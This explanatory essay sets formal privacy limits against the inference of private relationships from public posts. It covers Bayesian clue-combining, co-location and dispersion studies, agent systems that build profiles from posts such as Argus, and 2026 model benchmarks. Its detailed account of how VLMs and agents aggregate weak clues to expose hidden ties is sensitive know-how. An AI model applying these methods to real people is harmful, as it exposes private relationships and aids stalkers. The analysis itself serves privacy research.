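# Differential Privacy, k-Anonymity and the Inference of Private Relationships from Public Posts

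## What would it mean to limit what someone can infer about a relationship?

Differential privacy and k-anonymity are mathematical limits on disclosure. A census bureau or hospital can apply them when it publishes tables, statistics or a file without names from its records on individuals, so that readers can learn about the group without learning too much about any one member. Under k-anonymity, every record in the published file matches at least k − 1 others on the details that could single a person out. Under differential privacy, which computer scientists introduced in 2006, adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any published result.

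People also reveal a great deal about each other without a publisher releasing their data. They publicly post photographs, captions, tags and locations, and anyone who reads enough of these posts may work out that two people are partners, cousins or close friends, though neither has said so. This used to take a lot of patience, but two kinds of AI system have made it easier. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a holiday photo and its caption, it can describe the people, read a street sign behind them and suggest a location. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. It can collect posts from several people's accounts and compare their dates and places without a human directing each step.

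Do the formal limits put any bound on inference of that sort? An answer needs some vocabulary, most of it from official statistics.

### A fact that belongs to two people

A private social tie is a relationship that two people have not made public. They may separately choose to keep private whether the relationship exists, what kind it is and how close it is. Two colleagues may appear together on their employer's website, which shows that they know each other, but keep quiet about being a couple. Another couple may be open about their relationship but not mention that they have moved in together.

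Ana and Ben, an invented pair, are a couple, but neither says so online. Both post in public. Ana mostly posts pictures of food and walks, and Ben mostly posts running routes. Their friend Chloe posts too, and she likes group photographs. An observer who knows none of them starts with a rough estimate that about 1 in 1,000 pairs of people who live in the same city and follow some of the same accounts are couples.

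Ana could mostly keep her blood type secret by not mentioning it, but silence does much less to hide her relationship with Ben. Ben can expose it by posting a picture of a kitchen that readers recognise from Ana's posts. Chloe can expose it by tagging them both at a dinner, even if she doesn't know there is anything to hide. Ben's and Chloe's posts stay up even if Ana deletes everything she ever posted. Ben might also be happy for everyone to know while Ana is not, and no privacy setting on either account settles whose wish should be followed.

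### Mechanisms, releases and adversaries

The classical setting for formal limits is quite different from this one. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, describes an organisation that holds a dataset with one row per person and keeps the rows hidden. An analyst wants to know, say, what fraction of those people are over six feet tall. The answer comes from a mechanism, which is a randomised algorithm that takes a dataset and produces an output, called the release. A simple mechanism computes the true fraction and adds random noise. Because of the noise, a single dataset can give many different outputs, each with its own probability, and differential privacy is a condition on those probabilities.

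The adversary is anyone who tries to learn the private fact. The term comes from cryptography and need not imply malice, so a curious acquaintance or an advertiser counts as an adversary. Dwork and colleagues specify an attack by the adversary's aim and resources. The aim may be to put a name to a record, to reconstruct a secret column for nearly everyone in the data, or to find out whether a given person is in the data. The resources include computing power and auxiliary information, which is anything the adversary knows from sources other than the release. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gives newspapers, medical studies and labour statistics as examples of such sources. Auxiliary information can also be a co-worker's rough memory of when somebody watched a few films.

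In this setting, the adversary can access the hidden rows only through the mechanism. Ana's photographs, however, go directly from her phone to every reader without added noise. In the classical vocabulary, her posts are auxiliary information, meaning the adversary has them before any organisation releases anything.

### Identity, attribute and inferential disclosure

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for Europe's national statistical offices, defines disclosure as someone using released data to recognise a person or organisation, or to learn something new about them. Statisticians usually distinguish three kinds of disclosure.

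Identity disclosure happens when a reader can link a person to a particular record. For example, if a hospital publishes a file without names, a neighbour could identify Ana's row from her postcode and birth date.

Attribute disclosure happens when a reader can learn something about a person from the data, even without finding that person's row. The US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) includes a table of benefit recipients by county and race. In one county all 30 recipients are black, so anyone who knows that a particular resident receives the benefit can tell from the table that the person is black.

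Inferential disclosure happens when a reader can infer a value with high confidence from statistical patterns in the released data. In the standard example, which Hundepool and colleagues repeat in their glossary, the data show a strong correlation between income and house price. House prices are usually public, so a stranger can look up what somebody paid and estimate what that person earns.

The inference that Ana and Ben are a couple belongs in the same category as the house prices. Their relationship doesn't appear in any of the posts, so the observer infers it by combining what the posts show with general knowledge of how couples behave.

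Statistical offices have mostly decided not to try to prevent inferential disclosure. The main text of the European handbook names only identity and attribute disclosure, and the glossary gives two reasons why offices in general do not worry about inference. First, a main purpose of publishing statistics is to help people infer relationships between variables, so an office that treated every inference as a disclosure could publish nothing. Second, such inferences predict the behaviour of groups and are often poor guides to individuals. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, which helps aid organisations handle data, likewise says in *What types of disclosures can take place and be managed* that disclosure control techniques are not intended to prevent inferential disclosure.

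Of the two reasons for setting inference aside, the first, that statistics exist to support inference, will stay true however good AI gets. The second, that inferences about individuals are often poor, depends on accuracy. It fits a prediction of one person's income from one house price rather well, but it is a much less safe assumption about a model that has read several hundred posts by the person and the person's friends. If inferences about individuals become more accurate, the second reason no longer holds.

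*Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) recounts that a 2014 opinion on anonymisation by European data protection regulators lists inference as one of three attacks that anonymous data must withstand, along with singling a person out and linking records. The opinion defines inference broadly, as deducing one attribute from others with significant probability, and does not make clear whether any known technique prevents it.

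### Dalenius's aim

The most ambitious answer to the inference problem, and one of the earliest, came from the statistician Tore Dalenius in 1977. He defined a disclosure as occurring when the release of some statistics makes it possible to determine a value for a person more accurately than would be possible without them. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology reprinted his definition almost word for word a year later. Dwork and Naor state the corresponding goal, that access to the data should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without it.

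Dalenius's definition of disclosure covers people who did not take part in the survey and values the survey did not ask about. It also allows for what he called extra-objective data, an older term for auxiliary information. So if a table on commuting habits, combined with what a reader already knows, improves the reader's guess about whether Ana has a partner, the table has disclosed something about her, even if she never filled in a form.

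Almost any useful publication fails a test like that. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* gives the example of a study linking smoking to lung cancer. Somebody who knows that a neighbour smokes learns more about the neighbour's health from the study, whether or not the neighbour took part. Dalenius himself remarked that "elimination of disclosure is possible only by elimination of statistics" (quoted in Bailie, Gong and Meng, *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?*, 2024), and he considered complete elimination "not operationally feasible" (*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, 2017). The 1978 committee adopted his definition but warned that zero risk would end a large proportion of the releases then being made. Dwork and Naor later proved that no useful release can eliminate disclosure in his sense against every possible adversary.

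One response is to narrow what counts as a privacy violation. Dwork and colleagues do not call the smoking inference an attack on privacy, since research aims to learn facts about the population and the neighbour could not have prevented the finding by staying out of the study. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* recommends the same approach for European law, so that an inference would count against a release only if it depended on the person's own data being included. This is a sensible rule for a publisher, but it is less reassuring to Ana and Ben, who care whether people find out and may not care much which dataset helped.

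### Measuring what an observer learns

The other response is to accept that people will learn something from a release and to measure how much. Bailie and colleagues put Dalenius's definition in terms of belief. The adversary assigns one probability to the private fact before seeing the release (the prior) and another afterwards (the posterior). If the two differ, there has been a disclosure, and the size of the difference is the amount of disclosure.

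The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999, one case in which the fact is true for every 999 in which it is false. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the fact is true than if it is false. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The rule comes from writing Bayes' theorem once for "they are a couple" and once for "they are not", then dividing one by the other. The division cancels the overall probability of the evidence, which is hard to estimate.

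Suppose Ana and Ben each post a picture from the same small seaside town on the same weekend. Suppose also that 20% of couples who post as much as they do would produce such a coincidence over a year, and that 0.4% of other pairs would. These percentages are invented. The likelihood ratio is 20 / 0.4 = 50. The prior odds were 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are 50 to 999, or about 1 to 20. The posterior probability is 50 / 1,049, or roughly 4.8%.

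Even if a clue is 50 times more probable when two people are a couple, they probably aren't one, because couples were so rare among such pairs to start with. To reach even odds from a single clue, the observer would need a likelihood ratio of 999.

In these terms, Dalenius's aim requires every possible release to have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 for every private fact about everyone. Later statisticians relaxed this to allow a small gain in knowledge. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* traces the most common versions to definitions that George Duncan and Diane Lambert proposed in the 1980s. Some versions cap the change from prior to posterior. If an observer put somebody's cancer risk at 15% before a study, a cap of one tenth of the prior would require the estimate afterwards to stay between 13.5% and 16.5%. Other versions cap the posterior itself, whatever the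 prior was.

The two kinds of cap give opposite results for Ana and Ben. The observer's estimate rose 48-fold, from 0.1% to 4.8%, where a cap of one tenth would have stopped it at 0.11%. A rule that forbids only posteriors above 50% would allow this rise. Which result seems right depends on what the observer does next. A newspaper that prints only what it is sure of could not use a 4.8% estimate, but someone who can investigate every lead would have a short list on which about 1 pair in 21 is a couple.

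The same paper points out another problem with capping the change in belief. If a study may change its readers' beliefs only slightly, it can report only what they already roughly believed, so surprising findings can't be published.

### Whether a guarantee holds, and whether it applies

Suppose Ana and Ben both answered a household survey that recorded who lives with whom, and the survey office publishes tables under some formal limit. An adversary then obtains a VLM, an agent and every public post in the city. Whether the limit still guarantees what it did before depends on whether its definition and proof assume anything about the adversary's skill or auxiliary information, so the answer differs from one limit to another.

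Without the survey, the observer has only what Ana, Ben and Chloe posted. People made this kind of inference before AI. The textbook chapter *Inference Control* describes a New Zealand journalist who identified many officers in the country's signals intelligence agency by studying lists of military and diplomatic staff for patterns in their assignments. Security services call this an aggregation attack, which combines low-level sources to reach a high-level conclusion. Whether a formal limit covers what the posts reveal about Ana and Ben depends on whether anyone holds the data back and releases it through a mechanism.

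People often confuse these two questions and can easily take a yes to one as a yes to both. The survey office's guarantee could hold against any model anyone ever builds, and the observer's estimate could still rise from 0.1% to 4.8%, or to 95%, on evidence that never passed through the office.

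## How do weak signals in public posts add up to a hidden relationship?

One coincidence at the seaside raised the observer's estimate for Ana and Ben from 0.1% to 4.8%. Most clues in public posts are weaker, so an observer has to combine several to raise the estimate much further. Years before VLMs existed, researchers had gathered the data needed to estimate likelihood ratios for several kinds of clue.

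### Being in the same place at the same time

Friends meet up and couples travel together, so people who know each other are in the same place at the same time more often than strangers are. David Crandall and colleagues measured this in 2010 using 38 million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, each marked with a time and coordinates. As the journalist Helen Knight explained in *Online photo coincidences betray your friends*, they divided the globe into cells of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude, about 80 km across at middle latitudes. They counted how often two photographers took pictures in the same cell on the same day, and compared the counts with the friendships users had declared on the site.

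A random pair of users had a 0.0134% chance of being friends. After three coincidences the chance was 5%, and after five it was nearly 60%. Three coincidences therefore have a combined likelihood ratio of about 390, and five have one of about 11,000, a geometric mean of roughly 7 per coincidence. A ratio of 7 is modest, as one would expect when a cell can hold several towns, but multiplying five of them together raises the chance of friendship from 1 in 7,500 to better than even.

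Crandall told Knight that the figures probably understate the effect, since many Flickr users hide their contacts or never list any. But people may take more photographs when they are out with friends, which would exaggerate it. Big events have the opposite effect, because thousands of strangers upload pictures from the same concert. Rensselaer's *Study of Social Network "Check-ins"* (2012), which describes research on Gowalla, a network whose users "checked in" to record where they were, similarly notes that two people picked at random at one event are unlikely to be friends. A shared place is therefore stronger evidence of a relationship when fewer strangers would have been there. Being at the same stadium on cup final day is almost no evidence, while being in the same village café on a wet Tuesday might be strong evidence.

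### Repeated routines

Similar habits can also reveal a relationship between two people who never post from the same place. *walk2friends* (Backes, Pang and colleagues, 2017) used Instagram check-ins made during 2015 in New York, Los Angeles and London, and treated two users as friends if they followed each other. About 30% of pairs of friends had no place in common, compared with more than half of all pairs. Having at least one place in common, at whatever time, therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5.

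Their program compares habits instead. Starting from each user, it takes random walks through the check-in records. Each walk goes from the user to one of the user's places, then to someone else who has checked in there, then to one of that person's places, and so on. The program is more likely to choose places that people visit often. A small neural network then turns the walks into a list of 128 numbers per user, so that users whose walks pass through the same places and people get similar lists. The program labels two users as friends if their lists are similar enough. It needs no examples of known friendships to train on.

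Given one pair of friends and one pair of strangers, the program scored the friends higher about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is equivalent to an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of about 0.8. For pairs with no place in common, the AUC was still about 0.7. Ben's running routes and Ana's café pictures could match in this way if both people keep returning to the same few streets, at different hours and on different days.

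### Appearing together, posture and setting

A picture of two people together is stronger evidence of a relationship than two pictures from the same place, because it shows that they have met. In *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013) took about 1.3 million Facebook users aged 20 or over who had named a spouse or partner on their profiles, hid the partner's identity, and tried to pick the partner out of each user's friends. Using photographs alone, they chose the friend who appeared in the most pictures with the user and were right 41.5% of the time. Every user had at least 50 friends, so a random guess would have been right at most 2% of the time.

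That method only counts photographs, but their content matters too. People stand closer to a partner than to a colleague, and some settings, such as a breakfast table or a hospital ward, are mostly for people who know each other well. *Hierarchical Multimodal Interaction Reasoning for Dyadic Relationship Recognition* (Tang, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) studies such cues in video of two people interacting. Its program tracks both people's faces, gaze, posture, voices and words, and learns which combinations to use. For distant relationships, it relied mostly on comparing the same cue in both people, such as their posture or speaking rhythm. For close ones, it relied more on links between different cues, such as one person's face reacting to what the other says.

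A still photograph doesn't record timing, so only distance, gaze and background remain. These are weak evidence that two people are a couple rather than siblings or best friends, who also lean on each other in pictures.

### Tags and comments

When the person who posts a picture tags the people in it, an observer doesn't need to recognise them. The number and wording of the comments also help. If someone asks under a picture when "you two" are coming to dinner, the observer has strong evidence of a relationship.

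Backstrom and Kleinberg combined 72 measures of interaction, including joint photo tags, likes, messages and visits to each other's profiles, and identified the right partner 56% of the time. An outsider would probably do worse, because only the platform has access to messages and profile visits.

### Shared friends

Sociologists have long used the number of mutual friends, which they call embeddedness, to measure how close two people are. But guessing that a user's partner was the friend with the most mutual friends was right only 24.7% of the time, because that friend often came from a large, tightly connected group such as a workplace or a college year.

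The friends a person shares with a partner, unlike those shared with others, come from different parts of the person's life. Backstrom and Kleinberg call this spread dispersion. The dispersion between Ana and Ben is the number of pairs of their mutual friends who are not friends with each other and have no common friend in Ana's network apart from Ana and Ben.

Suppose Ben knows two of Ana's colleagues, two of her cousins and two of her old schoolfriends. Six people make 15 pairs. Only the three pairs within a group know each other. The other 12 pairs don't, so Ben's dispersion is 12. A colleague at the desk next to Ana's shares 20 friends with her, but they all work in the same office and all know each other, so the colleague's dispersion is 0.

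Dividing dispersion by the number of mutual friends and picking the friend with the highest score identified the partner 48% of the time. A refined version, which gives more weight to mutual friends who score highly, reached 50.6%. It did much better for married users (60.7%) than for people "in a relationship" (34.4%), probably because it takes time for a partner to meet the user's friends. Adding all the interaction measures raised overall accuracy to 70.5%.

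Backstrom and Kleinberg already knew that each of these users had a partner and that the partner was among the user's friends. Predicting whether someone had a partner at all was much harder. In a sample where 59.8% of users were in some kind of relationship, their best program classified 68.3% correctly. Most of the gain over guessing that everyone was in a relationship came from facts like age. Friendship patterns added little; single people also have friends who know both their cousins and their colleagues.

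### What friends and relatives post

Relatives can expose Ana just as Chloe can, for example when Ben's mother posts a picture of the family lunch. Researchers have studied an extreme case, in which the person exposed has never joined the network. They call the information a company could work out about such a person a shadow profile.

In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) studied ties between people who had not joined a social network. Members often upload their email contacts when they join, so the company may know that the same member has written to two non-members. Using samples of Facebook data and simulations of how the network might have grown, they found that this information, together with the friendships among members, was enough to deduce a substantial share of the ties between non-members.

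Facts about a person's love life leak in a similar way. Sarigöl, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, showed that friends' profiles on a single network could predict the sexual orientation of users and non-users. Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, extended the test to relationship status, using the Internet Archive's copy of public pages from Friendster, which had since closed. According to his slides, *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, he concentrated on the first 20 million users, of whom 3 million had public information on their profiles.

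Garcia examined what the site's operators could have predicted, at each stage of its growth, about people who had not yet joined. The predictions rely on friends' tendency to resemble each other. For example, married people tend to have married friends. Predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contact lists, and each factor amplified the other. Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* adds that Garcia deliberately kept his predictions general and did not try to predict anything about individuals. He was therefore testing whether the method works at all, and his result is a poor guide to how much a determined company could learn about one non-member.

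In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) predicted that each user lived in the most common city among their friends, counting only friends who had joined earlier and had probably shared their contacts. The median error was 68.7 km, compared with 6,308.9 km for predictions from randomly chosen users, and 32% of the predictions named the right city.

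An outside observer can't copy these methods exactly, because contact lists go to the company and not to the public. But the observer can see public friend lists, tags and family pictures, which can be used in a similar way.

### Multiplying the clues

The observer can now go back to Ana and Ben, leave out the seaside weekend, and combine five more ordinary clues. All the likelihood ratios in this table are invented.

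| Clue | Likelihood ratio | Probability that they are a couple |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: same city, some of the same accounts followed | – | 0.1% |
| On several weekday evenings, both post from the same neighbourhood | 5 | 0.5% |
| Ana's food pictures and a picture of Ben's running shoes show the same common style of worktop | 8 | 3.9% |
| Their mutual friends come from circles that hardly overlap | 4 | 13.8% |
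| Chloe posts a picture of them side by side at a dinner | 10 | 61.6% |
| A week later, another friend posts a picture of them at a restaurant table | 3 | 82.8% |

Each clue in the table is weaker than the seaside coincidence, but their five ratios multiply to 4,800. With prior odds of 1 to 999, the posterior odds are 4,800 to 999, a probability of about 83%.

Now suppose the observer looks again at the last two pictures and sees the same wallpaper and the same shirts. The other friend was at Chloe's dinner and posted late. Once the observer knows that Ana and Ben sat together that evening, a second picture of the same evening is about as likely whether they are a couple or just friends. Its ratio should therefore be close to 1 instead of 3, which lowers the probability to about 62%.

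The general rule for two pieces of evidence A and B is

likelihood ratio of A and B together = ratio of A × ratio of B given A.

Multiplying the separate ratios is correct only if the clues are independent, meaning that, both among couples and among other pairs, one clue doesn't change how likely another is. Otherwise the observer counts some of the evidence more than once, and the error grows with each repeated clue. If the restaurant picture appeared on five accounts and the observer counted a ratio of 3 for each, the combined ratio would be 1,600 × 243, and the probability would come out at 99.7%. A person working by hand might notice that all five are the same picture, but a program that multiplies ratios from hundreds of posts without checking where each came from can give a probability near 100% based on a single dinner.

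Clues can also depend on each other without being duplicates. "Not a couple" covers siblings, flatmates and best friends as well as strangers. Suppose that of 1,000 pairs like Ana and Ben, one is a couple, four are close in some other way and the rest are strangers. If every clue is as common among those four pairs as among couples, the clues can rule out the 995 pairs of strangers but can't separate the remaining five. The probability that Ana and Ben are a couple can then never exceed 1 in 5, however many clues the observer finds. The ratios in the table are right, if at all, only while most of the alternatives are strangers. After the first few clues, most of the alternatives are close friends, and another dinner picture does little to rule those out.

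In the Facebook results, when the person with the highest dispersion score wasn't the partner, it was often a relative. For married users, the top choice was the spouse 60.7% of the time, and the spouse or a family member 75.8% of the time. To identify partners more accurately, an observer needs clues that couples produce and close friends don't, such as an anniversary.

### Rare ties and false positives

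The 83% also depends heavily on the starting probability. Ana and Ben began at 1 in 1,000 because the observer had already narrowed the search to pairs with some accounts in common. If the observer had considered every pair of adults in a city of a million people with 250,000 couples, the starting probability would have been about 1 in 2 million, and the same five clues would have raised it to only 0.24%.

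At one setting in Los Angeles, the program that Backes and colleagues tested on Instagram data caught 80% of friends and wrongly flagged 34% of strangers, a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. They tested it on equal numbers of friends and strangers, which is a fair way to calculate an AUC. Among all the users in the city, though, pairs of strangers far outnumber pairs of friends, so even a method with a very good AUC can produce a list made up almost entirely of mistakes. The 30,679 users in Los Angeles form about 470 million pairs, of which 129,004 were friends. Applied to all of them, that setting would flag about 103,000 pairs of friends and 160 million pairs of strangers, so about 1 flag in 1,550 would be correct.

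An observer interested in one particular person has a much easier job. If Ana's partner is one of her 300 online contacts, each contact has a prior probability of 1 in 300 of being that partner. Clues with a combined likelihood ratio of 4,800 would raise the probability for one contact to 94%, if the clues really were independent. False positives therefore protect Ana less against a jealous ex than they protect a whole city against a search for hidden couples.

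### What a learned model changes

The older studies all used coordinates, times, friend lists or tag counts, which were already organized into columns. None of those columns records the worktop listed in the table. Before VLMs, someone had to look at the picture and notice it. A VLM can describe it in a line of text, which a program can then compare with captions, dates and other pictures. The VLM can also use general knowledge about how people live to judge what a clue suggests, though this means nobody has measured the likelihood ratios it implicitly uses.

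Reading clues is only part of the work, because most posts contain nothing useful and some contradict each other. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that giving a language model all of a person's posts and asking for a profile works poorly, so they split the job among several agents. One agent proposes facts, each with supporting evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5, and may suggest up to three values when unsure. Another compares the proposals with the profile so far and tries to remove duplicates and contradictions. The system worked only from text, but it was more than 120 times faster than human profilers and cost less than a fiftieth as much.

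*What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further with Argus, a system that reads images as well as text and is designed for clues that mean little until another post turns up. Argus keeps its working notes in a "cross-post evidence graph", which has entries for posts, pieces of evidence, and hypotheses (guesses at some private fact). Links record which post each piece of evidence came from and which hypothesis it supports.

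Argus marks each new hypothesis as a "candidate" and looks for evidence that would confirm or refute it. If the result is suggestive but not sufficient, it marks the hypothesis "unresolved" and checks it again whenever the graph changes. For example, two toothbrushes in a bathroom picture might suggest that Ana lives with somebody, but one could belong to a visiting friend. A person scrolling through her account would probably forget them, while Argus can keep the hypothesis until a picture posted months later settles it. Argus drops hypotheses that later evidence contradicts and turns well-supported ones into "derived evidence", which can then support further hypotheses. At the end, it merges overlapping evidence and reports the best-supported value for each fact, or a vaguer one if it can't establish the precise value.

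Peng and colleagues tested Argus on 50 invented users with generated posts and pictures. The users' profiles contain 28 kinds of private fact, including family members and marital status, and about 63% of the facts that the posts expose need clues from more than one post. In one example, a woman's post about baking a matcha cake at home at the weekend is labelled as helping to reveal her marital status and a family member. The graph seems to help Argus infer such facts, since its score on them fell from 0.56 to 0.38 without it.

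This design deals with some of the problems in the arithmetic above. Argus links every piece of evidence to its source, so it has the information to notice that two clues come from one dinner, and its merging step removes at least some of the overlap. Holding a weak guess open is also better than accepting it or throwing it away, the mistakes Peng and colleagues saw in a simpler agent with the same tools. But Argus's confidence score for a hypothesis isn't a posterior probability, and the design includes no explicit prior, so the system doesn't have to allow for how rare a tie is. Derived evidence can also compound errors. If Argus misreads a worktop and wrongly accepts that Ana and Ben share a flat, later guesses based on the flat all depend on that mistake but can look like independent support for a relationship.

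Argus also investigates one account at a time. For Ana, it would miss Ben's running routes and Chloe's group photographs, which provide much of the evidence in the table. Extending the search to other accounts would add those clues, but it would also add friends, cousins and colleagues who might be mistaken for a partner.

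## How well do current models infer relationships in controlled tests?

Three tests from 2026 measure how often current models correctly infer relationships or other private facts. The first uses single photographs, the second short recorded conversations, and the third whole social media accounts. The tests also take their correct answers from different sources, which affects what the scores mean.

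### Two people in one photograph

Jin, Li and Sun (2026), in *VeilLens*, present a tool that edits photographs before people post them. To see how much unedited photographs reveal about relationships, they first tested four leading VLMs on 454 pictures from People in Social Context (PISC), a public research collection. They drew a numbered box around each person and had the models choose one of six labels for each of 1,109 pairs of people: friends, family, couple, professional (such as colleagues), commercial (such as a salesman and a customer) or no relationship. The prompt told the models to reason step by step, never to refuse, and to guess if unsure.

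Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 73.1% of the pairs correctly, GPT-5.2 72.9%, Gemini 3 Flash 68.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 67.5%. A program that always answered "professional", the most common label, would have scored 35.8%. The models had no names, captions or other posts, so they were able to infer a lot about relationships from a single picture.

These scores provide very little evidence of how well models identify couples. Only 37 of the pairs were couples, so a model that got every couple wrong could still have scored almost 97%, and Jin and colleagues don't report accuracy for each label. They do report a coarser score, which merges friends, family and couples into "intimate" and the professional and commercial labels into "non-intimate". Gemini 3.1 Pro rises only to 77.8% on that score, so more than four-fifths of its mistakes on the original labels were about whether two people were close, dealt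 with each other through work or trade, or had no connection.

A bigger problem is that the labels treated as correct are strangers' judgments. *Dual-Glance Model for Deciphering Social Relationships* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) describes how PISC was made. The researchers collected pictures from Flickr, Instagram, Twitter, search engines and older research collections, partly by searching for words such as "friends" and "co-worker". Five paid crowd workers then looked at each picture and chose a relationship for each pair of people. The majority choice became the label, and the researchers discarded pairs without a majority. Nobody asked the people in the pictures how they were related.

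Strangers often disagree about the relationship between two people in a photo. In *Visual Social Relationship Recognition*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2018) describe a slightly larger version of the collection. Workers agreed with the majority between 74.1% and 92.6% of the time, depending on the relationship, even after the researchers excluded pairs on which fewer than 60% agreed. They argue that the minority answers "are not necessarily wrong". Their program, now long out of date, recognised 54.7% of couples and tended to mistake couples and relatives for friends.

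The 73.1% therefore measures how often the model agreed with strangers' impressions, and it is slightly below the rate at which individual workers agreed with the majority on the hardest relationship. How often the model was right about the actual relationship is unknown. Suppose, hypothetically, that the majority label is correct for 85% of pairs. A model that agrees with the labels 73% of the time could then be correct for as few as 58% of pairs, if it made all the majority's mistakes, or as many as 88%, if it made none of them. VLMs learn from pictures and text that people produced, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

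For private social ties, the labels are biased as well as noisy. If Ana and Ben are hiding their relationship and sit a careful distance apart in Chloe's dinner picture, most workers will call them friends, and a VLM that notices something and answers "couple" will be marked wrong. A model scores well by matching the impression that two people give, which a couple hiding their relationship are trying to control.

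Models trained for the task agree with the workers more closely. *SocialFusion* (2025), a VLM trained on several social tasks at once, scored a mean average precision of 88.5 on PISC's relationships, up from 79.5 for the previous best system. This metric measures how well a model ranks the pairs for each relationship, averaged across relationships, so the scores can't be compared with the accuracy figures above. They also depend on the same kind of labels.

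### Twenty seconds of conversation

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a person or a model can tell from a 20-second clip if two people already knew each other. It avoids the problem of labels by using recordings from a project that had noted whether each pair did.

Friends often reveal that they know each other by talking about things they have done together. To prevent this, Girard and colleagues chose clips in which every pair plays the same ice-breaker game, discussing questions such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. Of the 96 pairs, 48 already knew each other and 48 had just met, and nobody appears in more than one pair. The researchers also balanced the pairs by recording site and by whether the two people were the same gender.

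Each clip comes in three versions: a transcript, the sound alone, and the video with its sound. A separate panel of 92 to 94 people judged each version, and each person judged about 32 pairs. The test also includes 26 model entries from seven companies, with some models entered several times using different settings or versions of the clips. Nine entries used transcripts, twelve used audio, and only five, from Google and Meta, used video.

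| Version | Average person | Majority of the panel | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Audio | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

On transcripts, neither people nor models reliably beat the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the words alone didn't reveal the answer in this game. On audio and video, the best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash) beat guessing, and the gap between them and the human majority was too small to be statistically reliable.

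That does not show that the two are equally good. With only 96 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the best model runs from 56.8% to 75.3%. Picking the best of twelve audio entries after the fact also slightly inflates the top score. Only three of the 26 entries, all Google's, did significantly better than chance.

The models also reached their scores differently from people. On video, the best model recognised 91.7% of the strangers but only 41.7% of the pairs who knew each other, while the human majority recognised 74.5% and 70.2%. Girard and colleagues say the models behave as though strangers were the more common answer, and so need more evidence to answer "familiar". They doubt that the models simply learned that most pairs of people are strangers, because the tendency varies so much between models. One audio model classified every pair as familiar, while another classified every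 pair it judged as strangers.

An observer looking for rare ties might prefer the cautious model. It labelled as "familiar" 20 of the 48 pairs who knew each other and 4 of the 48 pairs of strangers, a likelihood ratio of 5. The human majority's ratio was about 2.8. The model misses more ties, but its "familiar" label is stronger evidence of one. Its ratio is very uncertain, however, because it depends on only four mislabelled pairs. Neither ratio alone would be enough to identify rare ties reliably.

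Accuracy depends on how many of the pairs are strangers. If only one pair in ten knew each other, the same model would get 86.7% of pairs right and the human majority 74.1%. A program that always answered "stranger" would do better than both, at 90%.

Seeing the two people helped human raters more than it helped the models. The average person gained about 4.5 percentage points from video compared with audio alone. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained three points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost nine and Meta's Muse Spark lost three. This matters for public posts because photographs have no audio.

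The models can read pictures, since VLMs scored far above guessing on the PISC pictures, which show settings and activities. The project recorded the conversations in a motion-capture studio with fixed cameras, so the clips show no kitchens, restaurants or other guests. Current models may learn more from the surroundings than from how two people behave towards each other, but this is only a guess because the two tests ask such different questions.

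Some pairs misled nearly everyone. A clip's difficulty depended much more on the pair than on the person judging it, and the pairs that were hard for people tended to be hard for models too. Some friends may show no sign of their friendship in 20 seconds, in which case a better model would not help.

FriendBench counts friends, relatives, partners and colleagues all as "familiar", so it can't show whether a model can tell a couple from two colleagues. Peng and colleagues' program doesn't address that question either, but Tang and colleagues do try to separate acquaintances, friends, family and couples with theirs, partly using the same collection of recordings. Girard and colleagues themselves warn against using these models, or this task, to make consequential judgments about real people.

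### A whole account

An observer reading Ana's posts has more than one picture or clip to work with. Of the three tests, SopriBench is the closest to that situation. It is the set of invented users on which Peng and colleagues tested their agent system, Argus.

To make the invented users realistic, Peng and colleagues first studied 11,243 posts from 318 public accounts on Instagram and the Chinese platform Rednote. They noted how posts revealed private facts, for example through tickets, badges and repeated routines, and kept only those patterns. Gemini 3.1 Pro then generated the 50 users and their hidden profiles, selected which facts would leak and through which clues, and wrote ten posts per user. An image generator produced 1,569 pictures, which seven people corrected. In a survey with 104 valid responses, people correctly judged whether a picture was real or generated 61% of the time.

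The true answers in these tests are certain because the researchers' software generated them, but someone planned each clue so that a reader could find it. Real accounts contain many accidental details that point to the wrong answer, and generated posts may contain fewer.

Peng and colleagues score each system with what they call the Privacy Exposure Score (PES):

PES = Σ(gⱼ × sⱼ) / Σsⱼ

The sums run over the facts that a user's posts leak. For each fact j, gⱼ measures, from 0 to 1, how precisely the system inferred it. For a home address, the right city gets partial credit and the exact address gets full credit. A wrong or missing answer gets 0. The weight sⱼ, from 1 to 5, measures how sensitive the fact is for that person. For instance, Peng and colleagues argue that revealing a minority sexual orientation can do more harm than revealing that someone is heterosexual.

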